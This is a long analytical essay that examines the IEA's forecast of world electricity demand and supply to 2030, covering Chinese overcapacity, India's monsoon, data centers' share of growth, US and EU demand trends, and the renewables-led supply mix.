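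The forecast could still be too high, because Chinese factories use electricity to make more than they can sell. The authorities call this problem "involution", meaning that companies keep expanding capacity and cutting prices instead of improving their products. Chinese producer prices have been falling since October 2022. At the end of 2024, Chinese warehouses held about 165 GW of unsold solar modules, 15% more than all the advanced economies had installed that year.

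In 2025 the government began a campaign against this kind of competition, and solar companies started to cut back. The largest makers of polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar cells, discussed a $7 billion fund to buy and close a third of the country's production capacity. Polysilicon output fell in 2025 for the first time since 2013. The IEA regards such cuts as a short-term correction and keeps its forecast.

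In the first half of 2025, when tariffs hit Chinese exports, the country's industrial electricity demand grew by only 2.4%, the IEA found at the time. If that rate lasted until 2030, Chinese industry would add about 420 TWh less than in the forecast. A second estimate of the possible shortfall comes from assuming that solar, battery and electric vehicle makers stop increasing their electricity use. Their use rose by about 230 TWh in the three years to 2024, and five more years at that pace would have added about 380 TWh.

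Either way the loss is around 400 TWh, and world demand would grow 3.3% a year instead of 3.6%. That would be a large error for a single sector in one country, but demand would still grow faster than in the past decade. The estimates leave out effects on the mines, shops and transport companies that depend on those factories.

### India and the monsoon

India's electricity demand grew by 1.4% in 2025, the lowest rate since at least 1972 apart from the pandemic year of 2020, even though the economy grew by 6.6%. In the first four months, demand was 5.8% higher than a year earlier. The monsoon then arrived in May, about nine days earlier than the ten-year average. For full-year growth to be 1.4%, demand in the remaining eight months must have been slightly lower than in the same months of 2024.

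In Uttar Pradesh, 24 mm of rain a day now lowers daily peak demand by close to 5.5 GW, compared with less than 1 GW in 2017, because farmers have switched to electric pumps. India's electricity use has therefore become much more sensitive to the weather in eight years, and a forecast that assumes normal weather, as the IEA's does, is likely to be further off in any given year than it used to be.

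The IEA forecasts growth of 6.9% in 2026, a rather modest rebound, although the agency calls it sharp. If the weather alone had cut growth from about 6% to 1.4%, a return to normal weather should restore the missing demand on top of the usual increase, for a total of nearly 11%. The IEA evidently doesn't expect that. One good reason is that 2024 was unusually hot, so a normal year would be cooler than 2024 but hotter than 2025. Industry had also slowed, which the monsoon doesn't explain.

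A second mild year would have little effect on the forecast for 2030. If India's demand growth fell from 6.4% to 1.4% again, the country would use about 80 TWh less, and world growth that year would be about 0.3 percentage points lower. Demand would recover much of that loss once the weather returned to normal. Normal weather would not reopen closed factories in China, so overcapacity is the more serious of the two risks to the 2030 total.

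A shortage of power plants could limit the growth of India's electricity use more permanently. India's Central Electricity Authority found that if states added only the capacity they have already planned, Uttar Pradesh would fall short by more than 38 TWh in 2030, or about 15% of its needs, and Tamil Nadu by 20 TWh. Including West Bengal, Assam and Maharashtra, the total shortfall would be nearly 80 TWh, about a seventh of the forecast growth in India's demand.

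The IEA's growth figure depends on the states contracting more supply. They still have time to do so, and their record is encouraging, as unmet demand across India has fallen by 97% since 2017.

### Has electricity overtaken the economy?

For most of the past three decades, world electricity demand grew no faster than gross domestic product (GDP), or only slightly faster, except around economic crises. The IEA writes in the executive summary that demand outpaced economic growth in 2024 for the first time in three decades outside crisis periods, and it expects demand to keep growing faster than the economy through 2030.

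In the demand chapter, the IEA makes the weaker claim that demand had not grown *significantly* faster than the economy in a normal year before 2024. Demand could still have grown slightly faster than the economy in some of those years.

There are good reasons to expect such a change. A driver who replaces a gasoline car with an electric one travels the same distance and may add nothing to GDP, but uses more electricity. The same is true of a household that installs a heat pump. Greater efficiency holds demand down, as it did in rich countries after 2010.

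So far, only 2024 provides evidence that electricity demand is outpacing economic growth. Demand grew by 4.4% that year, while the world economy grew by 3.3%. In 2025 demand grew by 3%, slightly less than the economy's 3.1%. The IEA attributes this reversal to the weather, while the refrigeration institute's summary mentions the 2024 change but omits the reversal.

That explanation fits 2024 better than 2025. Without the extreme heat, demand would have risen by about 3.5% in 2024, barely more than GDP. 2024 was also a leap year, and the extra day adds almost 0.3% to annual consumption. *World electricity supply and demand* (van der Leun, 2026) adjusts data from the energy think tank Ember for both temperature and the leap year, and estimates underlying growth at around 3.3% in 2024 and 3% in 2025. Ember's data measure generation rather than demand, so they aren't exactly comparable with the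 IEA's figures. By these estimates, underlying electricity growth matched economic growth in 2024 and almost matched it in 2025.

The weather had little net effect on electricity demand in 2025. The summer was milder than in 2024 in India and Southeast Asia, but colder winters elsewhere raised demand for heating, and the IEA puts the combined effect on buildings at less than 10 TWh. That estimate excludes Indian irrigation pumps, which could have affected whether electricity demand grew faster than GDP, since the gap between the two was only 30 to 40 TWh. It is therefore reasonable to treat them as having grown at about the same rate.

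China also has a large influence on the comparison. Its electricity demand has grown faster than its economy since 2020, and it uses 34% of the world's electricity while producing a much smaller share of the world's output. Outside China, demand grew by 1.9% in 2025, almost certainly more slowly than the economy. The comparison also depends on how GDP is measured. World growth is usually lower when economists convert each country's output at market exchange rates instead of adjusting for purchasing power, so electricity demand would outgrow GDP more often at market rates.

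If the world economy keeps growing by 3.1% to 3.3% a year, electricity demand would grow 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points faster than the economy under the IEA's forecast. Heat and the leap day shifted demand growth by about a full point in 2024, so one year of data isn't enough to confirm or refute a difference that small, and it would take most of the forecast period to see it clearly.

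## How much of the growth comes from data centers

Data centers account for about 9% of the growth in electricity demand that the IEA expects by 2030. They used 485 TWh in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the summary of a special report from April 2026. The increase of 465 TWh is 8.6% of the 5,395 TWh that the world adds in the February forecast. (The two figures come from different reports by different teams, though Eren Çam, who directed *Electricity 2026*, contributed to both.)

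Data centers' share of the world's electricity use rises from 1.7% to 2.8%. If they used no more in 2030 than in 2025, and everything else went as forecast, world demand would grow by 3.3% a year instead of 3.6%.

| | Added by 2030 (TWh) | Share of world growth |
|---|---|---|
| Appliances and other equipment in buildings | at least 1,300 | about 25% |
| Chinese industry other than steel, chemicals and minerals | close to 1,000 | about 18% |
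| Air conditioning and heat pumps | about 800 | about 15% |
| Transport | at least 540 | about 10% |
| Data centers | about 465 | about 9% |
| *of which in the United States* | about 210 | about 4% |
| Everything else | about 1,300 | about 24% |

The figure for air conditioning and heat pumps is rough. The IEA attributes almost half of the growth in buildings to cooling, heat pumps and data centers together, and subtracting the data centers leaves 800 TWh.

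The IEA expects data centers to account for about half of the 420 TWh of new demand in the United States. That is about 210 TWh, or roughly 4% of world growth. It expects China's lighter industries to add nearly five times as much, so overestimating their growth by a fifth would create an error about as large as the entire increase from US data centers.

In 2025 data centers contributed about 70 TWh of the roughly 800 TWh of new demand, or about 9%. Their yearly addition rises to 93 TWh in the forecast, but their share of growth stays about the same because the IEA expects other demand to grow faster too.

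### How the estimate has moved

| Published | Latest use | Use in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, *Energy and AI* | 415 TWh in 2024 | 945 TWh |
| April 2026, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh |
| November 2026, *World Energy Outlook 2026* | about half the 2030 figure | about 1,000 TWh |

The first estimate, from the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of *Energy and AI*, implies growth of about 15% a year. Data centers' electricity use had grown by 12% a year over the previous five years, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*, so the IEA was already assuming that growth would speed up. Electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, which the IEA considers in line with its projection.

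A year later the agency raised its 2030 figure by only 5 TWh, although the largest technology companies had invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and planned to invest 75% more in 2026. The IEA explains that these companies are competing for scarce electricity, grid connections, chips and capital. High-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, is in short supply and will probably remain so through at least the end of 2027. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article by a former State Department adviser who reviewed the 2025 report, the only significant revision was a near-term cut to the IEA's high-growth case.

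*CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) gives the November figure as approximately 1,000 TWh, and *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) gives roughly 1,000 TWh in the Stated Policies Scenario. This could be a small upward revision from 950 TWh or just 950 rounded up. At exactly 1,000 TWh, data centers would account for 9.5% of world growth.

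Several similar numbers are easy to confuse:

- The 2025 report also estimated how much energy is needed to supply data centers. PC Gamer's *Report estimates AI energy demands will quadruple in the next few years* gives these figures as 460 TWh in 2024, more than 1,000 in 2030 and 1,300 in 2035. They are about 11% higher than the consumption figures, probably because they include losses on the way to the data center.
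- The figure of 460 TWh also appeared in *Electricity 2024*, where it was the estimate for 2022 and included cryptocurrency mining.
- AI-focused data centers will use 465 TWh in 2030, as Enlit World reports. By coincidence, that is also the growth of all data centers between 2025 and 2030.

AI-focused sites triple their consumption over those five years, so they must have used about 155 TWh in 2025. They add about 310 TWh, or two-thirds of the growth in data centers and just under 6% of the growth in world electricity demand. The other third comes from ordinary data centers, which also run some AI.

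ERRA's *IEA Report* notes that in 2025 the IEA expected consumption by AI-focused sites to more than quadruple by 2030. The later projection that it will triple isn't a downgrade, because the earlier one started from 2024 and these sites' consumption rose by 50% in 2025.

### Why a small share can strain a grid

Transport adds slightly more electricity demand than data centers in the forecast, but its demand is spread over millions of homes and charging points. A 1 GW data center running at 80% capacity uses 7 TWh a year at one site, as much as 3.2 million electric cars use.

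Data centers also tend to cluster. In some of the main growth markets, planned sites would together need more power than the local system now supplies at its peak, according to a report on *World Energy Outlook 2026* by the Chinese financial news site JRJ (2026). Fewer than 100 large AI projects would need 50 GW, about the United Kingdom's peak load.

IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centers in the UK could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. The IEA forecasts that data center demand worldwide will grow by 465 TWh, which is an average draw of 53 GW. If the British data centers ran at 80% of capacity, they alone would account for three-quarters of that growth. It is much more likely that a large part of this capacity won't exist by 2030 than that the IEA's forecast is far too low, partly because some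 requests are duplicates or speculative applications, known as phantom projects.

Even data centers that do get built are difficult to plan for. A company can build one in two to three years, while new power plants and transmission lines often take longer. Companies also tend to ask for larger grid connections than they need at first, then add servers gradually, so a grid operator may know the size of the connection but not how much power the site will draw in its third year.

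Constant demand is only partly a problem, because it adds less to peak load than the same energy used in fewer hours. A data center that uses 1 TWh a year at a steady rate adds about 0.11 GW to peak load. Air conditioners that use the same energy over the equivalent of 1,000 hours at full power add 1 GW, about nine times as much. Steady demand also makes good use of power plants and lines. The IEA compares it to reliable passenger numbers on an airline route, which can lower the average ticket price.

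Constant demand becomes a problem where the system has little spare capacity, because generators have to meet it both at the summer peak and on winter nights, when solar panels produce nothing.

The power use of AI data centers also swings from one second to the next, because the thousands of chips working on a training run start and stop calculating more or less together. The IEA finds repeated swings of more than 50% of rated server capacity within a second. At a site with 1 GW of servers, that would be like a medium-sized power plant switching on and off, unless batteries or other equipment smooth it out.

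The clusters' location also determines which fuels supply them. Kitson reports that by 2030 natural gas will provide around 60% of the electricity for large US data centers, and coal will provide nearly half for AI data centers in China. In the EU, renewables will meet around 70% of data centers' needs. The IEA expects data centers' carbon emissions to rise by 70% while their electricity use doubles, so emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by about 15%.

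### How to estimate what data centers use

Most countries have no official statistics on data centers' electricity use, so researchers usually estimate it from the equipment the data centers contain. They estimate the number of servers in use from how many manufacturers have shipped and how long customers keep them. They multiply this by the power each server draws at full load and adjust for the servers' actual workload. Then they add the electricity for cooling and other support equipment. Engineers express this overhead as a ratio called power usage effectiveness. A ratio of 1.2 means the building uses 20% more electricity than its computing equipment does.

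For example, a million AI chips that each draw 1 kilowatt, including their share of the rest of the server, draw 1 GW at full load. With average utilization of 60% and a ratio of 1.2, they use 6.3 TWh a year. With utilization of 80% and a ratio of 1.4, they use 9.8 TWh, or 56% more. Both sets of assumptions are plausible.

Counting AI servers has become more reliable because a few companies make most of the chips. The IEA uses server shipments as a key input for its near-term estimates, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. But shipped chips may sit in a warehouse until their building has power, and a model that counts them as running will overestimate demand. A model will underestimate demand if old servers stay in use longer than it assumes.

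Mark Mills went wrong at the second step in 1999 by assuming that each PC used far more power than it did. Rated power is still usually higher than actual use because manufacturers and builders leave a safety margin.

Companies' own reports provide a partial check. Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta used more than 110 TWh in 2023. If data centers' electricity use grew by 12% in 2024, the world total in 2023 was about 370 TWh, so these four companies accounted for at most around 30%. Companies that publish less, and small server rooms that are hard to count, used much of the rest.

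The IEA has also begun to monitor construction at 93 large AI sites by satellite, according to JRJ, and has found that data center capacity grew tenfold in two years. In the April report, capacity more than tripled in 18 months, a noticeably slower pace, so the two counts may cover different sites. A satellite image can show a finished building and its cooling equipment, but not how many servers are inside or how busy they are. Electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose by only half in 2025, and empty space in the buildings probably explains some of the difference between that and the growth in capacity. Capacity would be a poor substitute for metered consumption even if every site were visible.

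The reviewers of the IEA's April report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, had better access to such information than the reviewers of *Electricity 2026*. They included people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI company Mistral. Koomey, Kamiya and Coroamă, who have all criticized inflated estimates, also reviewed it, as did Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute. This is a good mix, but the companies still don't have to publish their data, and the IEA continues to ask for more systematic disclosure.

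Any forecast for 2029 or 2030 depends mostly on assumptions about investment, efficiency and how people will use AI, because shipments and construction provide little information about those years.

### Efficiency against growing use

The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year. Data centers' total consumption is growing anyway, although a much slower fall of about 84% over eight years was enough to keep it nearly flat in the 2010s.

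A simple AI text query now typically uses less electricity than running a television for the same time. For a 100-watt television and a ten-second reply, that means less than about 0.3 watt-hours. The IEA calculates that replacing all conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data centers' electricity use.

Video generation, reasoning (where a model works through many intermediate steps before answering) and agents that carry out long tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple query. A billion simple queries a day at 0.3 watt-hours each would use about 0.1 TWh a year. The same number of requests at 1,000 times the energy would use 110 TWh, more than a fifth of what all data centers used in 2025. An average per query therefore means little without the mix of tasks.

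The IEA's figures for 2025 can be used to estimate how fast AI use is growing. If energy per task fell by a factor of ten while AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity, they could have done about 15 times as much of the same work. Major AI providers reported three times as many active users. That would mean about five times as much work per user, including the training of new models. The estimate is rough because the tenfold gain applies to a fixed task, and companies often use efficiency gains for larger models. Still, new users alone can't explain the rise in electricity use.

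More efficient chips don't reduce a data center's power needs, because companies pack more of them into the same space. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects it to increase another fourfold by 2027. A single rack of servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could then have the same peak demand as 65 households.

Data centers' electricity use will keep rising only as long as the amount of computing grows faster than efficiency, and someone has to pay for that computing. AI companies' revenue grew fivefold in a year, which suggests that customers value AI. But the investment is now too large for technology companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so they depend on capital markets. If investors lost confidence, construction could slow even while people were still interested in AI.

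### Higher and lower forecasts

In 2025 the IEA published three alternatives to its base case. *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes them. AI spreads faster in the high-growth case, which the agency has since scaled back for the near term. Efficiency gains are larger in the second case. In the third, called "headwinds", adoption slows or infrastructure bottlenecks hold back construction. Data centers use between 700 and 1,700 TWh a year by 2035, depending on the case.

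In the headwinds case, data centers' consumption would grow by 3.7% a year from its 2025 level, about as fast as total world electricity demand. To reach the high case's 1,700 TWh, it would have to grow by 13% a year for a decade, which is slower than it grew in 2025.

In the base case, growth slows sharply after 2030. PV Tech reports that the high case could be as much as 45% above the base case, which implies a base case of about 1,170 TWh in 2035. Growth would then fall from about 14% a year before 2030 to between 4% and 5% afterwards. This could be too cautious even if the IEA's report is right about 2030. In April 2026, the agency said demand could be higher after 2030 if investment relieves the shortages and energy-intensive uses of AI spread quickly.

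Until about 2028, the supply of chips, grid connections and equipment limits what companies can build, so even very strong demand for AI may not raise electricity use much above the forecast. After that, electricity use depends more on how much computing customers will pay for and how quickly efficiency improves.

In 2020, Anders Andrae estimated that data centers would use 974 TWh in 2030, which now looks very close to the IEA's projection. The agreement is probably mostly luck, since his 2015 estimate was three times as high. Data center demand grew 17% in 2025, which doesn't support Ralph Torrie's view that forecasters overestimate AI's electricity demand, though one year is weak evidence.

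Data centers would not be the main source of growth in electricity demand this decade in any of the IEA's cases. If their electricity use reached 1,700 TWh by 2030, five years earlier than in the high case, and all other demand grew as forecast, they would account for about a fifth of world growth. To account for a quarter, they would need to use more than 2,100 TWh in 2030, growing by 34% a year, twice the 2025 rate.

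### Do data centers drive the surge?

Data centers are not the primary driver of growth in global electricity demand. The IEA reached the same conclusion in an earlier *World Energy Outlook*, according to the energy news site Latitude Media. That edition raised the agency's base projection of electricity demand by 2,200 TWh from the previous year's, more than four times what all data centers used in 2025.

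Data centers probably account for about a sixth of the acceleration in world electricity demand, nearly twice their share of total growth. In the forecast, the yearly increase in world demand rises from about 700 TWh to about 1,080 TWh. Data centers add 93 TWh a year in the forecast, while they probably added just under 30 TWh a year in the past decade, assuming they used around 200 TWh in 2015.

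Data centers make up a larger share of electricity demand growth in some rich countries than they do worldwide. Without new data centers, US demand would grow by about 1% a year instead of 1.9%. In its 2025 report, the IEA expected data centers to account for more than half of Japan's demand growth to 2030. A reader in either country could reasonably think that data centers cause most of the growth, and then assume that the same is true everywhere.

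Air conditioning's share of growth has also been misreported. Evans reports that in *World Energy Outlook 2026* cooling accounts for 40% of the growth over the next decade in "useful energy", the cooling, heat or motion that people get. An air conditioner typically moves several units of heat for each unit of electricity, so cooling's share of electricity growth is much smaller. JRJ reported the figure as 40% of the growth in energy demand, which makes cooling look several times more important than data centers. In the February forecast, cooling and heat pumps together add less than twice as much electricity demand as data centers.

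AI could also change energy demand outside data centers. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. It also finds that known uses of AI, such as better control of industrial processes, could save more than 13 exajoules a year by then, or about 3% of the energy that final users consume. That equals about 3,600 TWh, three times what data centers would use in the base case, though much of it would be fuel rather than electricity. The savings depend on companies adopting these tools widely, and energy companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle is a lack of digital skills.

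## Why demand is rising again in the United States and Europe

Advanced economies' share of the growth in world electricity demand averaged about 5% over the past decade but reached 17% in 2024 and almost 20% in 2025. The IEA expects it to stay near that level. In the United States, about half of the new demand comes from data centers. In Europe, the forecast depends more on vehicles, cooling and heating.

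The step from 17% to 20% doesn't mean that growth sped up in rich countries. World demand rose by about 1,150 TWh in 2024 and 820 TWh in 2025, so their contribution fell from roughly 195 TWh to 160. Their share went up because growth slowed even more in most emerging economies. In Southeast Asia it dropped from 8.6% to about 3%, and India had its early monsoon. (China's growth slowed too, but its share of the world increase rose from 52% to 58%.)

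Electricity demand in advanced economies barely grew from 2015 to 2020, but these countries contributed 10% of world growth from 2020 to 2025. They are forecast to contribute 20% of growth to 2030, or more than 200 TWh a year. To meet that forecast, they would have to add slightly more demand every year than they did in 2024, when heat raised demand. The United States would add about 85 TWh a year, the EU about 60 and the other advanced economies 60 to 70 combined.

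### What adds 420 TWh in the United States

US electricity use grew by only 0.1% a year from 2005 to 2020, according to US Energy Information Administration (EIA) figures reported by the trade publication RTO Insider. The EIA is the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy and is separate from the IEA.

US electricity demand rose by 2.8% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025. Most of the apparent slowdown is because 2024 was a leap year. Without the extra day, growth would have been about 2.5% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. The US economy also grew by 2.1% in 2025, so electricity demand kept pace with it after decades of growing much more slowly.

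The IEA expects US electricity demand to grow by close to 2% a year through 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade. Data centers account for about half of the 420 TWh increase. The IEA does not quantify each source of the other half. Air conditioning and heat pumps add a significant amount, and so do factories, as companies bring production back to the United States and open chip and battery plants. Electric vehicles also contribute.

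The IEA's forecast for the other half of the growth, outside data centers, is fairly cautious. About 210 TWh over five years would raise US demand by roughly 1% a year, while total electricity sales grew by 0.8% a year from 2016 to 2025. Even with data centers included, the average American's electricity use will only pass its 2005 peak of 13,700 kWh by 2030.

### The cold winter of 2025

Cold weather raised US demand early in 2025. Heating degree days, which add up how far each day's average temperature falls below 65°F (18°C), were about 10% higher than in 2024. The EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026) lists electricity sales by type of customer, which helps to separate the effect of weather from more lasting causes.

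From January to March 2025, US households bought 29 TWh more electricity than in the same months of 2024, an increase of 8%. Over the other nine months, their purchases rose by only 3 TWh. The winter increase accounted for more than a third of the year's 83 TWh growth in total US sales. Without it, sales would have grown by about 1.4% instead of 2.1%.

That correction is probably too harsh, because some of the increase remained after the weather changed. The first quarter of 2026 had about 5% fewer heating degree days than the ten-year average, yet household sales fell by less than 2% and were still 6% higher than in early 2024. New homes and electric heating could explain some of the difference, although the East had a cold winter, which national averages can hide.

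Sales to commercial customers, which include data centers, shops, offices and schools, hardly depended on the winter. They rose 4% in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.7% in the milder first quarter of 2026. Over full years, they grew 3% in 2024 and 2.9% in 2025. In the 12 months to June 2026, commercial customers bought more electricity than households did, which hadn't happened in any calendar year from 2016 to 2025.

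The commercial figures also give a rough test of the data center forecast. The whole sector added about 43 TWh in each of 2024 and 2025, and the IEA expects data centers alone to add about 42 TWh a year. Unless they were already responsible for nearly all commercial growth, their demand has to grow faster than it did in those two years. (The categories aren't perfectly clean. Some utilities classify customers by how much power they draw instead of by their line of business, so a large data center may count as industrial.)

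### American forecasts and actual sales in 2026

The EIA publishes a forecast every month that covers only the current year and the next. Its forecasts for total US electricity use in 2026 and 2027 changed considerably over the year.

| Month of forecast | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 | Two-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1% | 3% | 2.0% |
| February | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| August | 1.7% | 2.9% | 2.3% |
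| September | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| October | 2.2% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The January figures come from the EIA (2026), which said they would amount to the strongest four years of growth since 2000. The other figures are EIA forecasts reported in Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026), Oil & Gas Watch's *AI demand expected to drive U.S. power use to record highs* (2026), the Arizona Daily Star, and Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026).

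The EIA now forecasts more growth in 2026 and less in 2027, but its average for the two years is still close to 2%, which matches the IEA's forecast. The two agencies probably share many assumptions about data centers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than actual electricity sales.

US electricity sales in the first eight months of 2026 were 2,810 TWh, according to the EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). That is about 2% more than in the same months of 2025, though the EIA may still revise the figures for both years slightly. Commercial customers account for about 70% of the increase.

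| | January forecast for 2026 | September forecast | October forecast | Actual growth, January–August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.7% | about 4% |
| Industrial | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | about 1% |

The January forecasts by sector are from the American Public Power Association, and the September ones are from the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). The total is close to what the IEA expected, but it is less evenly spread across sectors. Commercial demand has grown faster than the EIA forecast in January, while industrial demand has been weaker than expected for a second year. In January the EIA estimated that industrial sales had grown by 1.7% in 2025, but the actual figure was 0.7%. Growth from new factories is therefore the least supported part of the IEA's US forecast so far.

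The weather also affected sales in 2026. In the first half of the year, total sales were only 1.2% higher than in 2025, and commercial customers accounted for almost exactly all of the increase. The summer was hot, and sales in July and August were about 4% higher than a year earlier. In August, Maryland had 72% more cooling degree days (which are like heating degree days but count degrees above 65°F) than the year before, and its electricity sales rose by 12.8%.

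US power plants generated 6.8% more electricity in August than a year earlier, which the EIA links to warmer weather across most of the country, while sales rose by only 4.6%. Part of the gap arises because utilities report sales from bills that cover 28 to 35 days, so some of the electricity used for air conditioning in August will appear in September's sales. Readers of monthly data can easily mistake this delay for a change in demand growth.

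The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (November 2026) forecasts that power-sector generation will rise by 2.7% in 2026 and 1.2% in 2027, when it assumes a milder summer. Much of the difference is due to weather, so neither year alone is a good guide to the trend. The two-year average is again close to 2%.

### One state's effect on the US forecast

The EIA found in May 2026 that new data centers and large factories are raising demand most in Texas and Virginia. On 3 August, Texas governor Greg Abbott announced a pause on new data centers. Semafor's *US power demand to hit new highs on data center buildout* (2026) calls it a moratorium on construction, while the EIA describes it as a pause on connecting new projects to the grid during a regulatory audit.

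The EIA lowered its outlook for Texas slightly in August and made a larger cut in September. It reduced its 2027 forecast for Texas, Oklahoma, Arkansas and Louisiana combined from 829 to 790 TWh. This 39 TWh cut is nearly as much as the IEA expects all US data centers to add to electricity demand in a year.

Even after that cut, the four states account for almost 40% of the growth in US sales the EIA expects in 2027. If the pause lasts, developers could move some projects to other states, but they would need sites and grid connections there. One governor's decision can therefore affect the US forecast as much as the weather, and its effect, unlike that of a mild summer, doesn't average out over several years.

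### The European rebound

EU electricity demand grew by 1.6% in 2024 and 0.9% in 2025, or about 1.3% and 1.2% when adjusted for the leap year. Growth was steady but slow, even though a cold start to 2025 raised demand for heating and record heatwaves that summer sharply increased the use of air conditioning.

The IEA expects EU electricity demand to grow by about 300 TWh by 2030, or close to 60 TWh a year, up from a little over 20 TWh in 2025. Transport contributes more than 100 TWh and industry around 50. That leaves at most about 145 TWh for buildings, which the agency expects to be the largest contributor. Data centers make up a sizeable share of the growth in buildings, but most of it comes from cooling, heat pumps and ordinary commercial customers. Data centers would therefore add less than 75 TWh, at most a quarter of EU growth, compared with half in the United States.

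The 50 TWh from industry depends on a fairly modest recovery in demand. Industrial demand fell in 2022 and 2023, and in 2025 it was still some 10% below its 2021 level. If industry uses about a third of the EU's electricity, its demand has fallen by around 90 TWh, and the IEA expects a little more than half of that to return in five years.

EU electricity demand would still grow by about 1.9% a year if industrial demand did not recover. If industrial demand fell by another 50 TWh instead of rising by 50 TWh, growth would be about 1.5% a year. Both rates are higher than in 2025.

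The forecast for transport looks more demanding. If each electric car uses 2,160 kWh a year, as in the earlier calculation for the world, it would take about 46 million of them to use 100 TWh. The EU would have to add more than 9 million electric cars a year, while Europeans buy roughly 11 million new cars of all kinds. The IEA must therefore be counting on a lot of electricity for vans, trucks, buses and trains, or on cars that use more than this estimate. If transport added only half as much demand as forecast, the shortfall would be as large as if industry didn't recover at all. If both happened, EU demand growth would again be about 1.5% a year.

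Demand in 2025 was 3% to 4% below its 2021 level, and the IEA doesn't expect it to return to that level before 2028. Growth at the forecast rate of 2.3% a year would close the gap in less than two years, so the IEA presumably expects slower growth at first. If industry failed to recover, demand would return to its 2021 level only a few months later, but closing the gap at the 2025 growth rate would take about four years.

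The IEA expects electricity use per person in the EU to exceed the 2008 high of 6,410 kWh, but total demand of about 2,800 TWh divided by some 450 million people is only about 6,200 kWh each. The difference may arise because the per-person figures include losses in power lines, which the demand total leaves out.

In July 2025, the IEA's *Global electricity demand on course to expand robustly in 2025 and 2026* forecast that EU demand would grow by 1.5% in 2026. A year later, the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) raised the forecast to 2%. It attributed the growth to electrification, but also to a cold first quarter and cooling during heatwaves.

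This is an improvement on 2025, though the weather helped again. If growth is 2% in 2026, it would have to average 2.4% over the next four years to reach the February forecast, and EU demand hasn't grown that fast in any year since the energy crisis. Annual growth of 1.5% to 2% seems more likely on present evidence. The EU would then add roughly 190 to 260 TWh instead of 295. The shortfall would matter a good deal to European utilities, but it would reduce the forecast increase in world demand by no more than 2%.

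### Japan, Korea, Canada and Australia

The remaining advanced economies add about 300 to 360 TWh by 2030, more than the EU does. They include Mexico, Türkiye, the United Kingdom, Japan, Korea, Canada and Australia. The IEA expects growth to speed up in the last four, mostly for the same reasons as in the United States and Europe.

The agency also expects electricity use per person to rise gradually in Japan and Korea, although in Japan it has been declining since about 2009. Electricity already provides 25% to 30% of Japan's final energy consumption, so the country has less fuel-burning equipment left to replace than most rich countries. In Australia the share has stayed just above 20%, about the same as in the United States and the EU. Electric cars and heat pumps could therefore add more to demand there than in Japan, if people buy them.

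## The supply forecast: renewables, nuclear, gas, coal and emissions

The IEA expects power plants to generate 37,875 TWh in 2030 to meet the new demand, 5,874 TWh more than in 2025. Renewables would supply about 90% of the increase, with solar panels alone supplying more than half. Coal power would shrink slightly while gas power grows, and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions from power plants would stay near 13,900 million tonnes a year.

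The forecast fall in emissions would disappear if demand grew only slightly faster, by 3.8% a year instead of 3.6%, and coal and gas plants met the difference.

### How supply matches demand

The figures in this table come from the IEA's summary tables, and the yearly changes are averages over the five years.

| | 2025 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) | Change per year | Share in 2025 | Share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
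| Renewables | 10,734 | 16,059 | +1,065 | 34% | 42% |
| Nuclear | 2,850 | 3,279 | +86 | 9% | 9% |
| Gas | 6,805 | 7,731 | +185 | 21% | 20% |
| Coal | 10,760 | 10,284 | −95 | 34% | 27% |
| Oil, waste and other | 852 | 521 | −66 | 3% | 1% |
| Total | 32,001 | 37,875 | +1,175 | | |

Generation has to rise by more than demand, about 1,175 TWh a year against 1,080, to cover power plants' own use and line losses.

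Renewables and nuclear power together add about 1,150 TWh a year, or 98% of the growth in generation. Gas adds another 185 TWh, while generation from coal, oil and other fuels falls by about 160 TWh. Globally, most of the new gas power therefore replaces coal and oil. The IEA correctly says in its summary that renewables, gas and nuclear power together meet all the additional demand, but a reader could easily conclude that gas meets a large share of it.

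### Solar, wind and hydropower

Solar generation rose by 450 TWh in 2024 and by a record 620 TWh in 2025. The IEA's supply chapter, *Renewables and nuclear keep growing and setting records*, forecasts increases of a little over 600 TWh every year through 2030. Solar's share of world generation would almost double, from 8% to 15%. Solar would pass wind and nuclear power in 2026 and hydropower by 2029.

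This forecast is as flat as the old IEA projections in Auke Hoekstra's chart, although the chart shows new capacity instead of generation. With constant additions, percentage growth slows from nearly 30% in 2025 to about 12% in 2030. Solar generation has recently doubled about every three years, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). If that continued, solar would generate about 8,800 TWh in 2030 instead of roughly 5,700. The difference equals about 30% of all coal power.

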